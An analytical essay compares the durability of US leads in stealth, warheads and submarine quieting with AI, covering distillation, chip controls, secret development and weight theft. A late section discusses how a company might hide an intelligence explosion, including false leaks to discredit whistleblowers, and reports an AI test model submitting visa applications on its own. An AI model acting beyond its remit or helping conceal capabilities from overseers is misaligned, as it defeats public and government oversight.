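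Quality control was harder to improve than any one part. Cote recounts that when the US Navy found a new submarine, USS Gurnard, surprisingly loud, it traced the noise to many small flaws in suppliers' equipment. The remedy was strict, expensive inspection of suppliers and shipyards. The Soviet navy had less power to impose such inspections because the shipyards belonged to a separate ministry. By the 1980s the Soviet quieting programs involved 28 ministries and as many as 170 enterprises. The shipbuilding ministry also had a say in the noise requirements, and it did not agree to the 1990 standards for surface ships.

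A rival held back mainly by low priority should catch up soon after the priority rises. Stalin did this with the atomic bomb, which took four years once he gave the project everything it needed. Soviet submarine quieting took about 15 years from the expansion of 1969 to the Akula. It never had the bomb project's resources, but the involvement of 28 ministries and repeated orders from the top of the government suggest that lack of interest was no longer the main problem. The best explanation is that the Soviets started late because quieting was a low priority, then took so long because the work was technically and industrially difficult.

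### How expected difficulty affects the choice to compete

The formula shows when a rival fell behind but not why, because difficulty can also delay the start. Suppose a quiet submarine fleet is worth 10 billion rubles to a government. It would cost 15 billion in 1965, and the cost falls by 1 billion a year as engineers learn more, so the government waits until 1970. If the job had been easier and had cost 12 billion in 1965, the government would have started in 1967. Difficulty therefore causes three years of the delay, but the formula counts them as a later start. Conversely, a small budget lengthens development, which makes a low priority look like a lack of skill.

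Haas's explanation of the Soviet retreat to home waters runs into this problem. He argues that the Soviets did not retreat for lack of technical competence, because they were by then narrowing the gap in quieting. But he also attributes the retreat to their inability to find and destroy American missile submarines in the open ocean. Both claims can be true, since building a quiet submarine and finding one are different skills. But the dates weaken the first claim, because Soviet engineers began work on the long-range missile in the early 1960s, and it entered service five years before the Victor III submarine. The quieting that Soviet shipyards achieved in the late 1970s is poor evidence of what they could have achieved when Moscow committed itself to the missile.

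Haas thinks the long Soviet wait for an attack submarine comparable to the American ones reflected both different priorities and the American technical margin. He also suspects that the Soviet navy did not fully understand how far behind it was until it had Walker's reports. That is plausible, because American submarines could follow Soviet ones without being heard. A navy that doesn't know it is being followed will underestimate the value of quieting, so its decision to spend on something else is hardly an informed choice.

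### Why the Soviets built no stealth aircraft

Before 1980 the Soviet Union had much less reason than the United States to want stealth. Westwick traces the American program partly to the losses that Soviet-made air defenses inflicted on American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Soviet bombers faced no comparable threat over the United States, which by 1980 had no surface-to-air missiles defending it, and Soviet ballistic missiles could reach American cities anyway. Stealth would have been of some use against NATO's surface-to-air missiles in Europe, but radars and missiles that could shoot down American bombers were a more obvious purchase.

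The United States might also have started later. Aerodynamics experts at Lockheed, including Kelly Johnson, insisted that good flying qualities should determine an aircraft's shape. Westwick says this attitude had suppressed earlier stealth work at the company. The program went ahead because technical managers at the Pentagon and in the Air Force pushed for it, and because Lockheed put its radar experts in charge. So the Soviet military's failure to take up Ufimtsev's theory doesn't need a special explanation.

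Soviet military thinkers recognized the importance of stealth once the Americans had it. In the 1970s they developed the idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors find a target and precise weapons hit it quickly, and they later added stealth to it. According to Westwick, American strategists fully appreciated what their own new weapons could do only after studying these Soviet ideas.

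The absence of a Soviet stealth aircraft in 1991 is weak evidence that the Soviets could not have built one. The usual argument for difficulty is that a superpower that understood stealth and still built no such aircraft must have been unable to. This argument has some merit, because stealth depended on computers and the United States was well ahead in them. But Soviet writing about stealth does not show that the government had ordered an aircraft, and the Soviets had little time left. If they began serious work around 1981, they had ten years before their country collapsed. The Americans took nine years to field the F-117 and 16 to get the B-2 from contract to service. Differing needs explain the Soviet case better than inability does, at least until 1980.

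### China's small arsenal and late bomber

Chinese nuclear weapons are the best example of a rival choosing not to compete. China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country, but then kept only a few hundred warheads for decades, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands. A country that plans to retaliate against cities with a small number of large missiles gains little from lighter warheads. Poverty also limited what China could build, but China kept its arsenal small for years after it became rich.

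If China's leaders now want more refined warheads, they lack test data that they could have collected before 1996. The lag began because China's ambitions were modest, but it may now persist because catching up is hard.

China's H-20 stealth bomber is so far 29 years behind the B-2, because China started later and has taken longer to develop it. The United States awarded the B-2 contract in 1981, and the bomber entered service 16 years later. If work on the H-20 began in about 2003, China started 22 years after that contract and has already spent 23 years on the aircraft without showing it in public. On that estimate, the late start accounts for 22 years of the lag and slower development for the other seven, a figure that will grow by one every year until the H-20 enters service.

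China builds many J-20s, so lack of money probably doesn't explain the H-20's delay, and its engineers have already built stealthy flying-wing drones. Engines could be the obstacle, as they have been for the J-20. But China may also have let the program slip because missiles and fighters can do much of a bomber's work close to home. If one of the large drones enters service with a bomber's range before the H-20, low priority will look like the better explanation.

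## Which of these conditions hold for AI

China did not put off competing in AI the way it put off refining its warheads. In 2017 its government published a national strategy that called AI a "major strategic opportunity", as Horowitz noted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China and the United States were still racing to develop stronger models while voicing concern about the dangers. A late start can therefore explain little of China's lag in AI, although it explains most of its lag behind the F-117.

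That lag is short. In October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and the best of these models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train a model on questions like the public ones, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

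The research group Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Despite this short fielding lag, the American qualitative lead has lasted for years because American companies keep releasing better models before Chinese companies catch up. In stealth fighters the fielding lag was 12 years, but the United States has still not fielded a successor to the F-22, which entered service 21 years ago.

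### Why AI leads may be short

Horowitz made an early version of the argument in 2018. His adoption-capacity theory links the spread of an innovation to its cost and the reorganization it demands, and it predicts that technology with commercial uses will spread fast. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which had so many uses that companies everywhere had a reason to copy them. He thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or close followers. AI did spread quickly to China, but the leading companies are still concentrated in fewer countries than he envisioned.

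Scharre (2026), of the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with stealth in Foreign Affairs. He describes the United States and China as essentially at parity because Chinese models trail by only a few months. He expects that within months China's military will have models as good as those the US military used against Iran, and that other militaries and armed groups will get similar tools.

Chinese models had not reached parity with the best American ones by July 2026, at least in hacking. That month the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, probably the best Chinese model at the time, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in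 software that powers the Chrome browser. The American models ran their own code, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

But a weaker model can still do a lot of damage. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had broken into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

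Seven months is also short compared with the time a military takes to adopt something new. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) points out that the US Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test. If American units take two years to learn to use a new model well, China can have its equivalent long before they finish. Scharre and Horowitz both conclude that adopting AI well matters more than inventing it first.

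### Military-only use and a single buyer

Frontier AI meets neither condition. The US military uses much the same models as everyone else. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said that image recognition raised the number of targets that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The official said that adding Claude, a model that the American company Anthropic sells to the public, raised it to 5,000.

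By February 2026 about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). With that many customers, a company can pay for its next model without a government contract.

In 2018 Horowitz thought that some military software could give the first country to build it a longer lead. His example was programs that coordinate a whole battle at machine speed, which have no obvious civilian use. Military software also has to withstand jamming and hacking. A longer lead is still possible, although Maven suggests that commercial models can do much of the work. Horowitz later told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that people looking for an AI version of the stealth bomber are missing the point, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

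Selling to the public also makes AI easier to copy. A foreign company that buys access to an AI model can use the model's answers to train its own, whereas a country that buys an F-35 learns little about how to build one.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For example, a company that wants its model to solve hard programming problems can get a worked solution for the price of one query, instead of paying experts to write it or running its own model thousands of times until an attempt passes the tests.

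Distillation is also an ordinary business practice. Apple pays Google for permission to distill Gemini to improve Siri, according to The Free Press (2026). The dispute is about companies that distill models without permission. Scharre writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors doing this on a large scale.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, said in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. This is some evidence of deliberate distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet.

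Nobody knows exactly how much time distillation saves. At an event recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an American AI company put the lead at six to nine months and said it would probably be closer to 18 without distillation. The company wants the government to act against distillation, so it has a reason to give a high estimate of its effect. If the estimate is right, distillation has removed at least half of the lead. Klaus Fuchs and the other atomic spies saved the Soviets a smaller share, about two years out of six or seven.

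Distillation alone can't close the gap, because a company can distill only a model it can already query and then needs time to train its own. McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process. Distillation should also work badly for abilities the seller blocks. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a distiller would get fewer useful answers about it. That may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models, which the two institutes tested with the safeguards off. The Decoder, a technology news site, also suggested that distillation might explain the result.

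American companies seem to be getting better at stopping distillation. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish distillers. In June CNAS (2026) found existing defenses inadequate. By November, better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

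### Tacit knowledge in AI laboratories

Distillation also weakens tacit knowledge as a barrier. Workers in American weapon plants judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, and a rival could not get that skill from a document. If an AI model could make the same judgment from photographs, a rival with access to the model could collect a million of its answers and train another model on them, without anyone having to put the skill into words.

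But building a frontier model takes skills that its answers don't reveal. Engineers have to choose the training data, keep thousands of chips working together for months, and notice early when a training run is going wrong. If these skills are largely tacit, they should move with people, and they do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in November 2026.

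Meta's experience suggests that chips and money are not enough. It had plenty of both, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. It then hired researchers from competitors for a new laboratory.

AI researchers can change employers much more freely than weapon designers could. Noshir Gowadia, a former B-2 engineer who helped China design a missile nozzle, was sentenced to 32 years in prison. An AI researcher who takes general skills to a competitor usually breaks no law, though taking the employer's files can be illegal.

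Publication has spread know-how too. Horowitz noted that Google had opened its TensorFlow software to everyone in 2015, and that many researchers published their findings. Companies have since become more guarded, but the basic methods were already public. Still, outsiders can't always repeat published work, as physicists found when they tried to build cyclotrons from Ernest Lawrence's papers.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were a better test. OpenAI announced its first one in September 2024 but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated this major advance with its own reasoning model, R1, and published its method. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Distillation may have helped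 DeepSeek, although OpenAI hid most of its model's reasoning from users, which would have made the model harder to copy.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic favors tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to stress chips, but the speed of DeepSeek's work supports what Anthropic says about talent. Tacit knowledge probably slows a well-funded Chinese laboratory by months, whereas it may have slowed weapons programs by years.

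### Data and experience

No AI company has data as hard for rivals to reproduce as the American record of 1,030 nuclear tests. Developers train models largely on text and code that others can also collect, and no moratorium stops a rival from gathering more. Existing data matter even less when a computer can score the result, because a model can then learn by trial and error, which takes computing power more than records. Pruet and colleagues recall that around 2013 researchers trained neural networks to play Atari video games this way, without any examples of human play.

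Military data could become an exception. Steckler notes that the self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and that nobody has comparable data for unfamiliar battlefields. Unlike China's, the US military now has experience using language models in a war. But it manages its data poorly. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said its data were unlabeled and scattered, and the Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Ukraine and Russia also hold much of the best evidence on drone warfare.

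### Chips as the closest parallel

AI chips have much more in common with stealth aircraft and quiet submarines than AI models do. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Making them requires equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The hardest machines to replace are the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block their sale to China.

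The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

smallest detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and has a numerical aperture of 0.33. The best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, have figures of 193 and 1.35. With the same k, the EUV machine prints details about 3.5 times finer. Engineers can get finer details from an older machine by printing one layer in several passes, but each pass costs time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others. Scharre reports that China has kept making progress with these older machines.

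Skill matters in chipmaking because small errors multiply. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips work. Raising each step's success rate to 99.99 percent brings that to 90 percent. A factory makes this improvement by finding and fixing one small fault after another, much as the US Navy did to quiet its submarines. Some of what the engineers learn is tacit, but as with Chinese fighter engines, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difficulty comes from missing skill and how much from the complexity of the technology.

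Unlike weapons, chips have millions of civilian buyers. Anyone who has an Nvidia chip can take it apart, yet China still struggles to match the best ones. This is further evidence that selling to a single buyer does little to make a lead last, and that a specialized industry with years of practice does more.

A sales ban also works differently for AI. The ban on F-22 exports kept foreign engineers from studying the aircraft, but China didn't need an F-22 to build the J-20, whereas a Chinese AI company needs advanced chips to train its models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, considers this lead in computing power a bigger American advantage than the models themselves.

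Companies also need chips to run a model after training it. In 2018 Horowitz expected finished programs to need far less computing power than their training did. That makes copying cheaper, but serving millions of users still takes many chips. Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but McGuire says it is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on data-center chips, almost all of which come from American firms. China could therefore build a model as good as the best American one and still lack the chips to use it as widely.

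### Export controls and the November 2026 rule

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but its policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although none had arrived by April, according to Scharre.

Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Other companies rented chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. McGuire says the White House accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

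A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this kind of remote access. It requires a license before a foreign data center can provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. A week later, the Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The rule is too new to have shown results.

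Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag behind the American frontier. If each new model is six months behind on the day it comes out, a release every six months leaves the company's best model between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. A release every year leaves it between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average. A shortage of chips would probably also make each new model weaker, which would lengthen the lag further.

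Z.AI may have found a way to need fewer chips. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size, and which the company says matches models with two to three trillion because of a new design. If that is right, the controls may be pushing Chinese engineers toward more efficient methods. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new rule and American companies' crackdown on distillation.

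Over a longer period, export controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy from Nvidia. The controls will probably lengthen China's lag in AI models while its own chips are much worse, but they give China a stronger reason to improve those chips. The controls also depend on allies, as Toshiba's and Kongsberg's sales to the Soviets showed.

Scharre thinks tighter controls, withholding models and acting against distillation could extend a three-month lead to 18 months, but he does not expect an enduring advantage. Eighteen months would be an eighth of the 12-year gap between the F-22 and the J-20.

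### Withheld models and AI that speeds up research

Published comparisons may understate the American lead because they mostly cover models that outsiders can test. Froman, who interviewed McGuire in the summer of 2026, said that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models publicly. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. If American companies keep their models private for four months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured gap of seven months means an actual gap of 11 months.

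Withholding a model also prevents distillation, since a rival can't query it. But a company that keeps its best model private gives up revenue and may lose customers to an American competitor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April that the best AI hacking abilities at the time would be widely available within 12 to 18 months. That is still a short lead, though longer than the usual lag behind released models.

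The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. An essay in Palladium, a political magazine, argues that an advantage in self-improving AI would grow over time, whereas the advantages from atomic weapons and stealth "eroded quickly". The essay is wrong about stealth, since no rival fielded a stealth aircraft for 34 years, but its argument about AI is stronger.

The same seven-month lead would matter far more if AI progress sped up. Suppose the ability of AI models, by some measure, doubles every six months, and China is seven months behind. American models are then about 2.2 times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every two months, and China follows the same path seven months later, American models become about 11 times as capable.

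The lag could also grow every month. If AI does most of the research, a country's progress depends on how many AI researchers it can run, and so on its computing power. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. American companies could also use their best models internally without selling access, which would leave Chinese companies with nothing new to distill. McGuire predicted that the American lead would grow over the next year.

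However, Chinese companies would also have AI researchers, even if fewer and weaker ones. Research may also run into limits that extra AI can't remove, such as the time it takes to train a large model or build a chip factory. In 2018 Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country could get so far ahead in AI that others would never catch up. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security officials, list the role of computing power and how quickly advantages erode among the main unknowns.

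A lead in AI might also determine who keeps the older leads. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Over the next ten years the field would make a century's worth of progress, and the US Navy's newest missile submarines would then face sensors their designers had not anticipated. The US could lose its advantage from submarine quieting even if no one else built a quieter submarine.

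### The five technologies compared

The table compares the older leads with AI on each condition. "Rival" means China for AI, and either the Soviet Union or China, as named in each entry, for the older leads.

| Condition | Stealth aircraft | Warheads | Quiet submarines | AI models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military-only use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Single government buyer | Mostly, apart from F-35 exports | Yes | Yes | No | No |
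| Specialized industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but it spreads in months | Yes |
| Data or experience rivals can't reproduce | Partly | Yes, while the testing moratorium holds | Partly, until the Soviets measured their own boats | Little so far | Partly, from years of production |
| Rival chose not to compete | Largely, at first | China did; the Soviets competed | Largely, until the late 1960s | No | No |
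| Fielding lag | 34 years for any stealth aircraft, 12 for a fighter | 4 years for a first bomb; unclear for later designs | 24 years from Thresher to Akula | About 7 months | Not over yet |

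## Whether frontier AI could be developed in secret

A lead in AI would last longer if rivals could neither see it nor steal it. A developer might try to hide its project's existence, its models' capabilities, its methods, or its models' weights. A national crash program would be too big to conceal, but a developer could probably hide a large jump in capability for several months.

### The size of a national AI project

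*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the US government could build if it pooled private companies' computing power and spent as heavily as it did on its largest past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo moon program reached 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho extended trends in chip sales and concluded that the government could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2027. A training run on that scale could use 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, about 500 times as many as the largest run carried out by mid-2025.

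The table compares this project with three real sites. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the Huawei site's capacity and puts that of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, at about 14 times as much. The New Mexico projection comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site or project | Computing power in H100-equivalents | Date |
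|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, among China's largest | 81,000 | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, the world's largest | about 1.1 million | November 2026 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million | projected for late 2028 |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 27 million | end of 2027 |

A project that large would leave other users short of chips. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sites Epoch AI was tracking in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, and the national project would have needed three-fifths of it. The total will be larger by the end of 2027, but customers would still notice if the government took so many chips from them.

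A secret project could be much smaller, and one with the computing power of Colossus 2 would need only about 2.5 percent of that world total. By Berg and Ho's arithmetic, it could train a model using about 20 times as many operations as the largest training run up to mid-2025. But it would have no more computing power than a leading company already has at one site, so any lead would have to come from better methods.

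### What satellites, chip sales and power connections reveal

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data center has to remove. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, then worked out how much heat they could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other buildings looked almost identical but had few cooling towers, so they probably hold no powerful AI chips. Water vapor above one tower and colored smears around moving fans suggested that the equipment was running.

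The photographs don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even with that uncertainty, an analyst can easily tell Horinger from a site the size of Colossus 2.

A Chinese project would probably be easier to spot than an American one because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work. Berg and Ho expected their project to draw 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. At Horinger it is roughly 2,600 watts, if the three working buildings account for three-quarters of the site's capacity. Berg and Ho assumed the more efficient chips of 2027 and may have been optimistic, but the gap is large.

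The power supply leaves traces too. Berg and Ho's project would use more power than New York City, which averages 5.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the average load on the American grid and 90 percent of that on Britain's. The project would therefore take just over 1 percent of American electricity, or 22 percent of Britain's if built there. Data centers typically cost $29 billion per gigawatt, so this one would cost about $215 billion, almost five times the cost of the whole B-2 program before adjusting for inflation.

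By September 2026, Epoch AI's public tracker covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts before studying them in overhead images. They would lose many of these clues if a government announced nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several tools for monitoring future AI agreements. A rival's intelligence agency, which has better satellites as well as spies, would probably find a very large new site during construction.

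An existing commercial site would be a better hiding place. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, SpaceX alone plans to build 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, more than Berg and Ho's entire project would draw. From above, a data center serving customers looks the same as one training a secret model. A government could hide a modest project inside a commercial data center if the staff kept quiet, but it couldn't hide one that used most of the country's AI chips.

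### Flerov's inference from silence

The Manhattan Project did not have to be hidden from satellites. Los Alamos appeared on no map, and families traveled there under code names, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people. Soviet spies still found out about it, and one Soviet physicist guessed just from reading journals that the Americans were working on a bomb.

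In 1940, Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

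Flerov was right, although American physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940, two years before the US Army took over the bomb project. It is unclear how much his letter mattered, because Soviet intelligence already had the British report that a bomb was feasible.

Silence about research would be weaker evidence of a secret project in AI, because companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. A leading company that stopped releasing models would be more suspicious, as would many well-known researchers leaving for employers they wouldn't name. But a company could keep releasing weaker models while it used its best ones privately.

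### Whether a company could hide what its models can do

AI companies rarely had models much better than the ones they sold, according to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay. But by the summer of 2026, the leading American companies were holding back models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The US government also expected to see models before the public did. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them.

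The public knows about models like Mythos because companies chose to disclose them. These disclosures show that a gap exists between private and public models, but not how large it is.

The 2025 essay considers a more extreme case, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people at almost everything. A company in that position might want secrecy. It would use its best models mainly for research, so it would have less need to sell them. Publicity could prompt competitors to spend more, spies to try harder, and a worried government to slow the company down or take it over. The company's government might also demand secrecy for military reasons.

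On the other hand, a company may need customers' feedback to improve its models, and it needs investors, who want to see growing sales. Foreign intelligence agencies would be watching. Building such a system would also take many workers, any of whom might reveal it.

The essay's main reply is that AI systems could replace most of the workforce. A small group of people could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could record all of those workers' messages and erase their memories. If each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month, the secret has about a 5 percent chance of surviving six months when 500 people know it and an 89 percent chance when 20 do.

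AI workers could also reveal a secret project by mistake. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. A company that ran thousands of AI workers in secret would have to make sure none of them did anything similar.

Money may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The essay gives a rough guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, though it includes a far wider range as plausible. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 alone. A company could also raise money by continuing to sell weaker models to the public, or by letting a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, use better ones. But investors would probably want evidence before they put in tens of billions, and showing it to them would increase the number of people who knew about the secret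 work.

People might not believe an employee who spoke out, because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Commenters on the essay thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of a model doing research by itself. One suggested that a company could make real warnings less credible by arranging false leaks in advance. The CIA likewise saw some benefit in press reports that mixed fact and fantasy about stealth.

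The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. That seems right if the secret only had to last months, which could be long enough to matter if progress were very fast. Keeping it for years would be much harder, because the company would have to keep raising money and building data centers without revealing their purpose to investors and suppliers. It is also easier to keep a secret from the public than from governments. A company could tell its own government everything and still surprise voters, and foreign spies might find out before the public did.

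### How long methods could stay secret

A rival can discover a secret method independently. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. They told nobody outside the intelligence world, but academic researchers worked out the same idea within a few years and published it.

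Pruet and colleagues use this case to argue that AI may shorten the life of technical secrets, because a capable enough model could in principle rediscover an algorithm or a physical trick, just as a clever enough person could. They add that outsiders might find it essentially impossible to detect an advance made inside a small data center.

Frontier AI methods are especially hard to keep secret because several companies are working on the same problems and researchers move between companies. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. A government project could keep its methods secret for longer by dividing the work among separate teams and restricting who could leave, as the Manhattan Project did. Even then, a method that depended on one simple idea would probably stay secret for months rather than years, though one that depended on hundreds of small engineering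 choices could stay secret longer.

### How hard it is to protect model weights

Stolen model weights are far more useful than stolen weapon blueprints. A country that obtained the B-2's drawings would still have needed years of factory work to build the aircraft, but a country that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. That country still wouldn't know how to build the next model, so a single theft would erase the leader's advantage for one generation of models.

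The weights of a large model can take up several terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. At one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send. If the data center limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice it.

Researchers at the think tank RAND have defined five levels of security for AI models, according to AI Frontiers. The lowest is meant to stop amateur hackers, and the highest to stop the most capable state agencies, which can assign more than 1,000 people to a long operation that combines hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said a national AI project would need the highest level if it was critical to keep a country such as China from stealing its models.

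Some of the necessary defenses did not exist when AI Frontiers published its article in April 2025. Nevo said nobody could connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that outsiders couldn't extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered part of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A developer could keep its model on computers with no outside connection, but then couldn't sell access over the internet.

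Staff are another weak point. A government background check can take months or years, and by some measures almost half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the Edward Snowden leaks, said the agency had to treat trusted insiders as possible threats. It began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Nevo thinks the strictest rules could apply to only a small group, because most researchers don't need to read the full weights.

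A company that serves millions of customers probably can't protect its model's weights against a state determined to steal them. A project that kept its model offline and gave very few people access to it would have a much better chance, though insiders would remain a risk.

By October 2026, the leaders of a new White House task force had warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" after incidents were unacceptable, according to Stan.

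### The call for a Manhattan Project and the objections

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in most intellectual work. According to Berg and Ho, the Department of Energy also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the months that followed.

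Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips could give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, and that a well-funded national project could reach a given scale about two years early. But they cautioned that engineers need time for smaller test runs before each big increase in scale, and that if the government started the project because of a war over Taiwan, it might lose its main source of chips.

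Recruiting talent is a practical obstacle to developing frontier AI in secret, because AI engineers have alternatives that physicists working on the atomic bomb in 1943 did not. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that if the government ordered top engineers to move to rural North Dakota, they would join a startup instead.

A government might also benefit from AI without taking it over. Militaries depend on electricity and ordinary computers, but governments mostly buy these openly and keep only the final military product secret. They could do the same with AI if a commercial model becomes useful to the military mainly through secret data and special tools. The US military's use of Claude in its targeting system supports this. A takeover would make more sense if the model itself were the weapon.

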